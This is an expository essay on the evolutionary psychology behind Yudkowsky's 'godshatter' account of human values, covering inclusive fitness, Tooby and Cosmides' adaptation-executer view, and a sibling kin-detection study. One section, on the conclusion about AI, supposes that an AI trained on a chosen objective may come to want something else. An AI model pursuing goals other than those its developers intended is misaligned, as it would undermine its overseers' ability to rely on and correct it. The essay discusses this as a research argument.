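# The evolutionary psychology behind the "godshatter" account of human values

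## Natural selection and the "godshatter" picture of human values

Evolutionary psychology studies the human mind as a product of natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1993), the two researchers who did the most to shape the field, describe it in *Evolutionary Psychology* as a way of thinking that psychologists can apply to any topic, such as vision, reasoning or social behaviour, rather than as a topic of its own.

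Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence (AI), drew on evolutionary psychology for the "godshatter" account of human values, which he set out in a short essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection has a single criterion, the spread of genes, yet it produced people who want sweet food, sex, music, status and the company of their children, and hardly any of them care about spreading their genes as such. The essay tries to explain why, and its explanation has since become a standard part of the argument that a powerful AI may not have the goals its makers trained it to have.

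### Selection and inclusive fitness

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) uses finches to illustrate the three ingredients of Darwin's theory, which are variation, inheritance and selection. Finches' beaks vary in shape, and chicks tend to have beaks like their parents'. Where nuts are the main food, finches whose beaks crack nuts well are more likely to live long enough to breed, so those beaks become more common in the next generation. This process involves no foresight. Giraffes evolved longer necks because those that happened to have longer necks ate better and left more young, not because any giraffe saw leaves high in a tree and evolved a longer neck to reach them.

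Natural selection favors survival only so far as it leads to reproduction. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a neural circuit that makes mothers risk death to save their children. The circuit shortens lives on average, but it still spreads if those who have it end up with more offspring.

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene can spread through its bearer's own offspring and also when its bearer helps relatives who are likely to carry copies of it. He called his measure of reproductive success, which includes both effects, inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, calculate it by starting with the number of offspring an individual would have had without any social interaction. They then add every gain or loss in offspring that the individual's own behaviour causes, to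 itself or to anyone else, weighted by the individual's relatedness to whoever is affected. Relatedness is 1 to oneself and 0 to a random member of the population.

A woman's relatedness to her full sister is one-half. Relatedness depends on the genes that vary from person to person, because only in those genes can one version spread at another's expense. The total number of shared genes can't be what matters, since chimpanzees share about 95% of a human's genes, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so if a woman carries a variant, there is a 50% chance that her sister received it too.

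Hamilton turned this into a rule. A trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by *c* and increases a relative's by *b* will spread if *rb* − *c* > 0, where *r* is their relatedness. Suppose a woman has one fewer child so that her full sister can raise three more. Then *rb* − *c* is ½ × 3 − 1, or +½, and a gene that inclines people to such help becomes more common. If the sister gains only one child, the result is −½ and the gene becomes less common.

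The rule works cleanly only when the effects of help add up. Two hunters together may catch more than twice what one catches alone, and then it is unclear how much of the surplus to credit to each, so inclusive fitness is no longer clearly defined. Levin and Grafen concede this to the critics but defend the concept as an approximation without which studying social behaviour would be close to impossible. They report that most biologists interested in design have agreed for decades that selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximizing inclusive fitness. The words "as if" matter more to the godshatter argument than the mathematics does. A biologist can predict how many eggs a bird will lay by assuming that it maximizes inclusive fitness, even though the bird has no concept of inclusive fitness.

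### Adaptations, by-products and the ancestral environment

Buss and colleagues' working definition of an adaptation is a heritable trait that develops reliably and exists because it helped with reproduction, directly or indirectly, during the period in which it evolved. Their examples include the fear of snakes. An adaptation doesn't have to work every time. People still die of snakebite, but the fear only had to work better on average than the alternatives. An adaptation can also appear after birth. Walking on two legs is an adaptation, and most children take about a year to start.

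Other traits, which biologists call by-products or spandrels, exist only because they come along with an adaptation. Bones are white because they contain a lot of calcium, which presumably made them strong, but the whiteness itself gave our ancestors no advantage. The belly button is what remains of the umbilical cord. Behaviour has by-products too. Cosmides and Tooby point out that people can surf because their ancestors needed good balance to walk upright, though no ancestor gained anything from surfing.

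To tell adaptations from by-products, Buss and colleagues look for signs of special design, such as complexity, precision and economy, and ask how likely it is that a trait with these features arose by chance or as a side effect. This is easy to judge for an eye but much harder for a taste in music.

The ancestral environment, or environment of evolutionary adaptedness, is the set of recurring conditions that shaped an adaptation. Cosmides and Tooby describe it as a statistical summary of the selection pressures behind one particular adaptation, so different adaptations can have different ones. They write that it "is not a place or time", though readers often take it to mean the African savannah. The eye's ancestral environment includes the way daylight falls on the earth, which has changed little, while that of the taste for sugar and fat includes a shortage of calories, which rich countries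 no longer have.

When conditions change faster than selection can respond, people keep adaptations that no longer serve reproduction. Cosmides and Tooby think humans are generally in this situation. Human ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers for well over 99% of the species' history, farming is only about 10,000 years old, and even simple evolutionary changes can take tens of thousands of years. They argue that this is why people learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, although sockets are the greater danger in most American communities. Yudkowsky's argument would mostly hold even if they were wrong about how much selection has done in the last 10,000 years, because his favourite examples, contraceptives and cheap chocolate, are much more recent.

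Yudkowsky also relies on a distinction, drawn in his companion essay *Evolutionary Psychology*, between the evolutionary cause of an emotion and what happens in the brain of someone feeling it. Anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, but this does not imply that an angry man is trying, even subconsciously, to have children. In Yudkowsky's example, a man and a woman meet in a bar. He likes her clear complexion, which was once a sign of fertility but here comes from makeup. She likes his confident smile, which was once a sign that a man could provide for children. They use a condom, so the evening does nothing for the genes of either. Both have acted on tastes that exist because they used to lead to children, and neither was mistaken about what they wanted.

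### The argument of *Thou Art Godshatter*

Yudkowsky's first premise is that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. This seems safe, since Hamilton's papers date from the 1960s, and *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* traces the earlier twentieth-century insights he built on to R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and others. The premise is only about the explicit concept. People have wanted children for as long as there are records, and one reader who commented on the essay cited sperm banks as evidence of how badly some people want one. But this is one desire among many, and a person can have it without valuing a niece exactly half as much as a daughter or giving up dessert for the sake of fitness.

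A creature that cared only about inclusive fitness would spread its genes better than a human does. It would have sex only to conceive. It would eat because it had worked out that food is necessary for reproduction, and it would stop eating candy once candy did more harm than good. Women of this kind would look after their grandchildren after menopause, and would kill themselves once they became sick enough to be a net drain on the family.

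Yudkowsky argues that such a creature is possible in principle. He rejects the objection that an animal without a separate drive to eat would starve, because an agent that values reproduction and knows that starving prevents it will eat for that reason. Likewise, an agent without a separate drive for curiosity will still investigate idly if it knows that doing so tends to pay off. The creature could hold any useful knowledge embodied in a human drive as an ordinary belief.

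However, the goal of maximizing inclusive fitness would be useless without knowledge of how to reach it. Reproductive success depends on things like reciprocal altruism (trading favours over time) and costly signalling (displays that convince because they are hard to fake), which biologists have understood for only perhaps fifty years. An early human who tried to maximize inclusive fitness using only what people knew then would have failed badly. So the genome would have had to supply both the goal and many facts about how to reach it.

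Yudkowsky argues that selection had no route to that design because animals learned from reward long before any could plan in general terms. Those early brains could not foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will live through the winter. But genes can build a brain that registers fatty food as good, and the animal then learns for itself which prey is tastiest. In his example of sweet food, an animal eats apples in autumn, stores the sugar as fat, survives until spring, mates, and has young in summer. The animal doesn't need to know any of this, because the apples taste good and it only has to work out how to get more off the tree. On this account, a useful reward closely follows behaviour and correlates with reproduction only through a long chain of later events.

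The capacity for general planning evolved much later, in human ancestors who were already motivated by such rewards, and they used it to pursue those rewards. This was a small evolutionary change, "a relatively simple hack" in Yudkowsky's words, and far smaller than building a fitness-maximizer from scratch.

A human engineer at that point would have started over, turning each old reward into a statement such as "fatty food usually helps reproduction" and giving the planner the single goal of reproducing. The planner could then have dropped fatty food when the statement stopped being true, and it would never have invented condoms. Selection can only favour small changes to what already exists, so it cannot rewrite a whole system at once. Yudkowsky compares the result to the human retina, which is built backward in a way no engineer would have chosen. He attributes the outcome to evolution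 being stupid and to the first brains being too limited to use anything but short-term desires.

So the one criterion became "a thousand shards of desire". People love sugar and fat, their sons and daughters, status, sex, singing and learning. In Yudkowsky's view, each of these matches a reward that once went along with reproduction, and people now pursue them whether or not they still lead to it. His examples are sex with birth control, chocolate, and Bach on a CD.

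This account is a reconstruction of the past, and Yudkowsky reports no experiment in support of it. The least contentious part is that learning from reward came before general planning. The list of rewards is more open to doubt. Besides eating and sex, Yudkowsky lists nest-building, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, discovering important truths, forming alliances and arguing persuasively, as if each had a separate evolved reward. He gives no evidence for the more complex ones and takes the general picture from evolutionary psychology.

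Another reader questioned the condom example, arguing that if people had barely been able to arrange enough sex for two pregnancies in a lifetime, they would by now find condoms repulsive. This seems right, and it means that how closely reward tracks reproduction is a matter of degree and depends on past selection. Yudkowsky allows something similar when he supposes that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness-maximizers, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. His argument describes creatures that became intelligent recently and have been under selection only briefly since.

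Yudkowsky is glad that humans evolved these values, though that is separate from whether his account explains them. He thinks a future whose inhabitants cared only about inclusive fitness would fill the galaxies with efficient replicators, and he finds that prospect dull. He admits that his taste for novelty and complexity has the same origin as everything else people want, but he doesn't think this counts against it.

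### Where the word comes from

The American novelist Vernor Vinge coined the word "godshatter." His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is set in a galaxy that contains superhuman minds called Powers. SuperSummary's study guide to the novel defines godshatter as the knowledge that a dying Power downloads into a lesser being. In the novel, a hostile rival destroys a Power named Old One. As Old One dies, it forces a vast amount of information into the mind of a man, Pham Nuwen. Pham can make sense of little of it, and he fears that as it becomes active he will be more Old One's tool than a human being.

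Yudkowsky never explains the word "godshatter" in the essay, though a reader did in the comments. The comparison works as an image of a large thing broken up inside a small mind, but it fails on the point that troubles Pham, which is that his godshatter has a purpose. It holds the knowledge he later uses to set off a countermeasure against the rival. The human desires in Yudkowsky's essay don't form a plan, and nobody put them there.

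### The conclusion about AI

The essay makes no argument about AI, and one commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept writing about evolution when his readers wanted to hear about machines. Companion pieces made the connection. The reference entry *Complexity of Value*, which lists the essay among its major posts, argues that if nobody can compress what humans want into a simple function, it is hard to build a powerful AI that does what humans want. The better-known conclusion treats selection as a kind of training. On this view, selection optimized for one criterion for a very long time and produced creatures that want other things, so developers who train an AI on a chosen objective should expect a system that wants something other than that objective. This conclusion combines the claims that such a mismatch can happen, that the substitute goals will be things that went along with the criterion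 in the past, and that the same should be expected of AI.

Which account of the mind is right affects what human values can teach us about training machines. If Tooby and Cosmides are right that the mind is a large collection of mechanisms, each specialized by selection for its own problem, then the shards come more or less ready-made from evolution, as the essay claims. If instead the genome supplies a few crude rewards, and learning and culture do the rest, people would still not be pursuing inclusive fitness, but their values would depend much more on what happens within a lifetime. That would be a different lesson for training machines. And if people do pursue reproductive success after all, through status, wealth or well-placed children, there is less of a mismatch between their values and inclusive fitness to explain.

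## Tooby and Cosmides on evolved mental mechanisms

The picture of the mind as a large collection of specialized mechanisms comes from work that Tooby, an anthropologist, and Cosmides, a psychologist, began in the 1980s. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they argue against what they call the Standard Social Science Model, the view that people are born with a general ability to learn and that everything particular in their minds comes from the society around them.

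Tooby and Cosmides accept the Standard Social Science Model's premise that infants everywhere have the same basic potential, so that a baby raised far from its birthplace grows up like the people who raise it. They deny that this makes the newborn mind empty, because infants could equally well share a great deal of built-in structure that responds to local conditions. Probably few social scientists ever held the model in so pure a form, and much of the debate since has been about how much structure evolution supplies and of what kind.

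### Why people do not maximize fitness

Yudkowsky's argument rests on a distinction Tooby and Cosmides draw in one paragraph of the chapter: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer runs the mechanisms that selection built in the past, whether or not they help it reproduce now. A fitness-maximizer does whatever would give it the most reproductive success in its present circumstances.

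Their reason is that natural selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to her particular situation. Selection can affect what a woman does this morning only through the nervous system she inherited, which produces her behaviour in response to what she perceives. The result often suits her situation because that situation resembles those in which the system evolved, but when the result doesn't suit it, nothing corrects her behaviour.

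Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximizers would ask how this increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms, if any, give humans a taste for salt, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago.

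The question about Susan's fitness assumes that salt helps her reproduce, but it may do nothing for her, or even harm her. The question about mechanisms can be answered either way. If salt was once scarce, a taste that made people eat it whenever they found it would have served them well, and the same taste will make Susan reach for salt now that it is always available. The question about mechanisms also suggests things to look for, such as whether people want more salt after sweating a lot. The words "if any" leave open the possibility that there is no special mechanism for salt.

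Explaining behaviour by conditions that no longer exist makes it too easy to invent conditions that fit. Tooby and Cosmides try to prevent this by requiring a proposed mechanism to pass two tests. It must be able to solve the problem it supposedly evolved to solve under conditions like those of the past, and it must produce what people do today, including behaviour that doesn't benefit them. Human colour vision passes both. It keeps the apparent colour of an object steady as daylight changes, and it fails under the sodium lamps in parking lots, which give off light unlike any in nature. Past conditions are much harder to establish for a taste or an emotion than for daylight, so the first test is weaker there.

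Tooby and Cosmides accept that some mechanisms work by pursuing goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they are sure that none has fitness as its goal. They say a goal like "maximize your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". They don't argue for this in the passage but cite other work, including Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*.

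Taken literally, the claim seems too strong. A programmer can write software that ranks actions by the expected number of grandchildren, and a man can resolve to father as many children as possible. The claim is easier to defend if it means that such a goal would be of little use, which is close to Yudkowsky's point that an early human with the goal would have lacked the knowledge to pursue it. Other evolutionary researchers, such as Richard Alexander and Paul Turke, took a more favourable view of fitness-maximizing. Whether people's behaviour fits it has to be judged from evidence about how they live.

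### The case for many specialized mechanisms

If behaviour comes from mechanisms, it matters how many there are and how specialized each one is. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby begin with the example of dung. A female dung fly that smells dung should land and lay her eggs, since her larvae eat it, while a human should move away, since it carries disease. The smell is the same, so the different responses must come from the circuits of the fly and the human.

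Problems differ within a species as well. Tooby and Cosmides (2000), in *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, compare the mind to a carpenter's toolbox, which holds many tools because no single one does every job. For example, a brother is one of the best people a woman can help, because he is likely to carry her genes, and for the same reason he is one of the worst people she could have a child with. A rule such as "favour the people you grew up with" would serve her well when choosing whom to help but badly when choosing a mate.

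Their best evidence comes from vision, which researchers have studied for decades by asking what it is for. Frogs have retinal cells that respond to bugs, and rabbits have cells that respond to hawks. Even seeing an object as the same colour in the morning and the evening turned out to require elaborate special machinery, because the light the object reflects changes so much. The machinery can solve this problem only by relying on facts about the world that the image doesn't contain. Tooby and Cosmides expect motives and social judgement to need the same kind of machinery.

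Tooby and Cosmides extrapolate from perception to the rest of the mind. They concede that, apart from language, perception was the only area psychologists had long studied in this way, which made it difficult to judge how well-engineered the rest of the mind is. They use language to show that a recent and purely human ability can be as intricate as sight, and they cite engineers' failure to build machines that could speak and understand. Engineers have since trained general-purpose neural networks to converse fluently, so the difficulty of the task is no longer evidence that a general learner could not do it. But the networks learn from far more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't show that children learn language the same way.

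A general learner also has to find out when it has succeeded, and the reproductive results of a choice come too late to learn from. Suppose a young man in the Pleistocene had to learn by trial and error whom to marry. Selection depends on how many descendants he leaves, which nobody can know until he is old or dead. If he married his sister, their children would be sickly somewhat more often, but within one family that would look much like bad luck. Selection in effect pools the results of thousands of such marriages, which no individual could observe.

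Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) give a version of this argument in *The architecture of human kin detection*. To learn which signs show that another child is a sibling, a child's mind would need some cases in which it already knew who was a sibling, so that it could check which signs went with them. But finding out who is a sibling is the problem it has to solve. They conclude that evolution must have specified the signs in advance.

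The argument overlooks that parents tell children who their siblings are. It also allows for less to be inherited than Tooby and Cosmides have in mind, since selection could supply a crude signal, as it does with the taste of sugar, and ordinary learning could do the rest. The argument gives good reason to think that something in the genome has to serve as a proxy for reproductive success, but it doesn't settle how much the genome has to supply.

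In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) also argue from what they call combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible courses of action. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps. A mind with no built-in sense of which options deserve attention would never get through them. This is a strong argument against a truly blank slate, but a much weaker one against a learner with a few broad habits, such as repeating what worked or copying people who do well, because these habits also reduce the number of options.

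The philosopher Samuels, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, raises a related objection to the two arguments for modularity he considers most plausible. What he calls the optimality argument holds that specialized mechanisms would outperform general ones, and the solvability argument holds that general ones could not solve adaptive problems at all. He contrasts the modular mind with one that resembles a library, in which the same general machinery consults many inborn bodies of knowledge on different subjects. Such a mind could handle mates and snakes differently without having a separate device for each. Both arguments support some sort of specialization, but neither gives much reason to prefer the modular mind to the library. The choice matters less for an account of human values than for psychology, because the specialized content comes from evolution in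 both cases.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that people can solve new problems. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they call this ability improvisational intelligence and distinguish it from dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed type of problem well. They consider the evolution of improvisational intelligence a profound puzzle. They suggest that people have it because they have so many dedicated programs, along with machinery for tracking where and when a piece of information holds. The psychologist William James made a similar proposal in 1890, arguing that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

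This reply answers the complaint that Cosmides and Tooby's theory portrays people as rigid, but it makes the theory harder to apply to particular behaviours. When people can work out new ways to get what they want, it is hard to tell which of their actions come from a dedicated program. Cosmides and Tooby attribute "a very large proportion" of human thought and action to such programs, but they don't say how they arrived at that estimate.

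No one has counted the mechanisms. In the same chapter, Tooby and Cosmides name friendship, incest avoidance, status, aggression and a few other domains, and add "hundreds of other functions". In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2015), they list inborn concepts that include *mother*, *cheater*, *snake* and *enemy*, and suggest that there may be thousands more. These figures are expectations. Some items on the lists have experimental support, but others have hardly any.

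Part of the dispute is about the word "module". The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it for sealed-off systems such as those of early vision. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban complain that critics attack evolutionary psychologists for holding that the whole mind is made of such systems, when evolutionary psychologists mean only that its parts have specialized functions. Woodward and Cowie, by contrast, accuse evolutionary psychologists of taking evidence for modules in one sense as evidence for modules in another. There are separate disputes over whether anything like these mechanisms is present in the brain at birth and over the best-known proposal, a mechanism for detecting cheaters.

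Tooby and Cosmides wrote in 2015 that learning and culture are not alternatives to their theory, because people can learn from one another only by means of evolved programs. They see culture as many different things, learned through different programs. A child picks up a fear of snakes from her mother through one program and the grammar of her language through another. Their theory is therefore consistent with values being learned, but evidence that people learn values of every kind by the same general process would count against it.

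### Why complex adaptations should be universal

Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1990 that any complex adaptation must be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. Their argument depends on how sex shuffles genes. They briefly restated the conclusion in a 2000 chapter.

Suppose a mental mechanism needs ten different genes and fails if any one is missing. If 90% of people carry a working version of each gene, and the ten are independent, about 35% of people (0.9^10) carry all ten. If only half the population carries each gene, about one person in a thousand has the full set. That person can't reliably pass it on, because each child receives a random half of that person's genes, and the other parent probably lacks several of the ten.

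A gene that is useful only alongside nine others cannot spread while those nine are rare. A complex mechanism therefore has to evolve one step at a time, and each new part must become common before selection can favour another part that depends on it. By the time the mechanism is complex, almost everyone has the genes for nearly all of it.

Universal genes don't imply universal behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides expect many adaptations to appear in only one sex or at a certain age, or to depend on circumstances. Their argument is about the design of evolved mechanisms, so it still allows people to differ by degree in traits such as height or perhaps anxiety. Genes that each slightly raise or lower such a trait don't need one another to work, so they can vary indefinitely.

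Within those limits, this is their most secure argument. It partly justifies speaking of human values in the plural and humanity in the singular, as Yudkowsky does. But it can't help us decide whether the mind has many specialized mechanisms or a few general ones, because a general ability to learn is itself complex and would have to be universal for the same reason.

### How a mechanism can regulate a feeling

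Most of the examples so far concern perception or reasoning. Explaining what people want also requires an account of motives, and Cosmides and Tooby (2013) include "regulatory variables" in their description of what each evolved system contains. A regulatory variable is a quantity that the brain computes from certain cues and uses to set the strength of a feeling or the likelihood of an action.

Tooby and Cosmides describe an animal example elsewhere. Male mice often kill pups that are not their own, which brings the mother back into breeding condition sooner. A male's first mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts off the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups a few days before any of his own could be born. He needs no concept of fatherhood, because in his species' evolutionary past the number of days since mating was correlated with whether the pups he met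 might be his.

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* page presents Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides' study of siblings as an example of the same approach applied to people. Relatedness should matter to human feelings for two reasons: Hamilton's rule favours helping close relatives, and inbreeding can harm children. Many people carry gene variants that cause harm only when a child inherits two copies, and at any given gene a child of full siblings has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies of the same ancestral version.

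People cannot perceive genetic relatedness directly. Lieberman and colleagues propose that the brain estimates it from cues that reliably indicated kinship in our evolutionary past, and continually updates this estimate, which they call the kinship index, for each familiar person. In their account, a higher index increases the desire to help that person and reduces sexual attraction to them, through separate sets of programs.

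Lieberman and colleagues predicted that people use two signs to recognize their siblings. The better one is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which they call maternal perinatal association. In a hunter-gatherer band, an infant your mother was nursing was almost certainly your brother or sister. But only the older of two siblings can use this sign, because the younger was not yet born when the older was a baby. For younger siblings, they proposed the number of years the two lived together while their parents were raising them, since children who share a mother tend to stay near her.

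This leads to the counterintuitive prediction that years of living together will strengthen both helpfulness and sexual aversion in people who lack the better sign, but will make little or no difference in people who have it.

### The study of siblings

More than 600 participants reported each sibling's age, whether the sibling was full, half, step or adoptive, and how long the two had lived together before the participant turned 18. Lieberman and colleagues counted the maternal sign as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they shared a biological mother.

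They measured altruism in 154 people aged 16 to 21, who described 287 siblings in total. For each sibling, participants reported how many favours they had done him or her in the past month and rated their willingness to donate a kidney from 0 to 6. A second group of 186 ranked 19 wrongful acts, from smoking marijuana to child molestation, as an indirect measure of their own aversion to incest. Two of the acts were consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister who were strangers to the participants. A third group of 455 rated how disgusting they would find kissing or having sex with their own sibling. Nearly all the women gave the highest possible rating, so the analysis of that measure covers only the 191 men. Most of the third group also ranked eight acts, some involving sexual contact with a sibling, by how disgusting they were.

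The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each measure. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Maternal sign absent | Maternal sign present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |
| Disgust, by ranking | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
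| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |

The results matched their prediction, and the pattern was much the same for willingness to donate a kidney as for disgust at incest. Altruism was high among people who had the maternal sign, however long they had lived with the sibling. Among those without it, altruism rose with the years they had lived together and took 14 to 18 years to reach the same level.

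Lieberman and colleagues infer that two very different kinds of feeling depend on one internal estimate, because the same signs affect both in the same way. They also infer that some process combines the signs before either feeling arises, because the maternal sign cancels the effect of shared years instead of adding to it. The first inference is weaker, because two separate processes that each gave priority to the maternal sign would produce the same results. A single estimate is the simpler explanation, but the data don't require it.

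They also considered other explanations, such as that people from stable homes might both live longer with their siblings and be more generous or more conventional. But years with a sibling did not predict how generous participants considered themselves in general. Moral opposition to sibling incest increased with years spent living with a sibling of the other sex and was unrelated to years with one of the same sex, although only 30 people were in that last comparison. People who had lived longer with a sibling also judged incest between mother and son more harshly, which fits their account less well. Lieberman and colleagues think this is a side effect, because those who live longer with their siblings also live longer with their mothers.

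### Weak points and later tests

The study inferred the maternal sign from the date the siblings began living together and knowledge of who the mother was. It did not ask participants whether they remembered their mother nursing the baby. The resulting score predicted altruism better than either piece of information alone, which is somewhat reassuring. But only about 25 of the older participants' sibling pairs in the altruism sample lacked the sign, and the younger sibling in those pairs was almost always a stepsibling or paternal half-sibling, whom people may treat differently for many reasons.

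A general learner who had simply taken in what her family told her would go by her beliefs about who her siblings were. Among younger siblings, however, years of living together still predicted all three measures of sexual aversion after the researchers controlled for beliefs about kinship, while beliefs predicted none of them after the researchers controlled for years. For altruism, beliefs about kinship were an independent predictor, with a correlation of 0.29, and shared years were only a marginal one, at 0.12. People seem to help their siblings partly because they know who their siblings are, so the same process doesn't govern both feelings as neatly as the model implies.

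Lieberman and colleagues tried to test belief against mechanism by studying people with an older stepsibling or adoptive sibling. These participants knew that the sibling was not a blood relative, but those who had lived with the sibling longer were more altruistic toward them and more disgusted at the idea of sex with them. The correlations were sizeable, at 0.38 and 0.47, but they come from 22 pairs and 16 pairs, so few that a handful of unusual families could have produced the result or hidden a larger one.

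The study also does not settle whether total years are the sign that counts. Some anthropologists had proposed that children form the aversion in an early period, as goslings attach themselves to whatever they see first. Among people without the maternal sign, the participant's age when the two began to live together correlated so strongly with the number of years they spent together (−0.79 to −0.92) that Lieberman and colleagues could not fully separate the two factors. In *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* a later team revived the early-period idea. They reasoned that siblings born less than three years apart should have a stronger aversion to incest than siblings born further apart, because they spend their most dependent years together.

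Later work has supported parts of the model. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012), in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, collected information on the families of 663 people and found that aversion was stronger where inbreeding would cost the participant's genes more, whether or not the participant was one of the couple. This fits the general theory but does not test the two signs. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* comes closer to doing so, because patchwork families have full, half and stepsiblings living together. It found that co-residence had more influence than genetic relatedness, which one would expect if the brain can use only signs of relatedness, but also if people simply grow fond of those they live with.

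*Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports the result that fits worst. Years of living with a sibling of the same sex predicted disgust and moral judgement, but years with a sibling of the other sex did not. This reverses the control result that Lieberman and colleagues had used to rule out family stability as the explanation. The researchers suggested that the participants, who seem to have been women, put themselves in a sister's place more readily than in a brother's, or that a sister has more to lose than a brother from an inbred pregnancy, but they warned that they had too little data to decide. Both comparisons rest on small groups, and larger samples are needed to tell which result was the fluke.

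Sexual aversion is a better test than helpfulness, because fondness would explain helping a sibling but would not predict disgust. It also shows most plainly the difference between executing an adaptation and maximizing fitness. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other, and anthropologists later tested this on people who were not related. Some were children whom Israeli communal settlements raised together in nurseries. Others were Chinese couples in which the husband's family had taken in the wife as a small child and raised the two together.

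The aversion served no biological purpose for these people, since their children would have run no special risk. Yet the nursery companions seldom married one another, and the Chinese couples had fewer children and more divorce and infidelity than other couples. The figures come from public records, which measure desire only indirectly, and a wife might resent a marriage arranged for her in infancy. That resentment wouldn't apply to the nursery companions from the settlements, who were free to marry one another.

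## What Yudkowsky took from Tooby and Cosmides, and where he differs

The nursery companions who seldom married one another were executing an adaptation that didn't benefit them. Yudkowsky took this way of describing people directly from Tooby and Cosmides. He doesn't mention them in *Thou Art Godshatter*, but he names them in an essay that leads up to it and in a long paper on AI that he wrote five years earlier.

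### The 2002 paper on AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) placed his theory of intelligence within the Integrated Causal Model, Tooby and Cosmides' name for their alternative to the Standard Social Science Model. He quoted their remark that evolution "has no privileged tendency" to build organisms on simple and general principles, and used it to criticize his own field. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that a single process such as logic or parallel computation would explain intelligence. He expected intelligence to need many interdependent parts that do different jobs. This view has held up poorly now that general-purpose networks converse fluently.

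Yudkowsky also sided with Tooby and Cosmides on by-products. He acknowledged that there are many theoretical reasons why a feature might not be an adaptation, but added that "in practice the adaptationists usually win". His own example, face recognition, makes this less clear. Humans seem to have a brain region specialized for recognizing faces, which an AI designer might discard as a human peculiarity. But evidence from patients with brain damage had suggested that the region also helps people become experts at telling apart other kinds of objects. Yudkowsky concluded that designers should be slow to discard such features. A critic of Tooby and Cosmides could equally conclude that a mechanism that looks specialized for one problem may be a general one.

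In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that in 2002 he had thought he was writing about AI but was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence.

### The formula, the taste bud and anger

The blog version of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, a companion to the godshatter essay, opens with Tooby and Cosmides' sentence and their names. In the version on the Read the Sequences website, the sentence appears three times in Yudkowsky's own text, and their names appear only in a reference at the end.

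His main example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago it led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. It still does, and it does not detect that bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied. Yudkowsky separates the cause of the taste bud from what it is and what it does now. It exists because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children. It is a molecular sensor connected to brain circuits that make a person want more of the same food. Today it may lead a man to eat chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, the opposite of the effect that made the sensor common.

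Yudkowsky also argues that modern people act on evolved tastes, which is different from doing whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band. Their sense of taste suited a world of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation, and they now use it in a world of cheap chocolate. They don't ask what would have helped their ancestors, who had no chocolate.

This is close to Tooby and Cosmides' account of Susan salting her eggs, but Yudkowsky leaves out their qualifier "if any" and their tests for a proposed mechanism. He presents the evolutionary history of the sweet tooth as settled. That does little harm for sugar, because few people doubt the story, but the same confidence matters more when he discusses curiosity or persuasive argument.

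In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) called it a "seductive error" to treat the evolutionary process and the workings of the mind as one thing, so that the "goal" of evolution becomes the goal of the organism. Yudkowsky made the same distinction 17 years later in his essay on anger, *Evolutionary Psychology*, where he says that evolutionary causes consist of ancestors and cognitive causes consist of neurons.

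Yudkowsky adds a useful test for hidden motives. A motive can be unconscious, but something in the brain has to keep track of its object. Stalin may have believed he was an altruist, but some circuit in his brain must have responded to gains and losses of power, or power could not have corrupted him. Anyone who thinks that people secretly pursue inclusive fitness should likewise be able to say what in the brain keeps track of it. The kinship index that Lieberman and colleagues propose would cover only one ingredient, relatedness.

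### Universality

Yudkowsky also repeats Tooby and Cosmides's argument that complex adaptations must be nearly universal. In the 2002 paper he illustrates it with an eye that needs five independent genes, and in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) he makes the same kind of calculation for six genes. The 2008 essay doesn't name Tooby and Cosmides.

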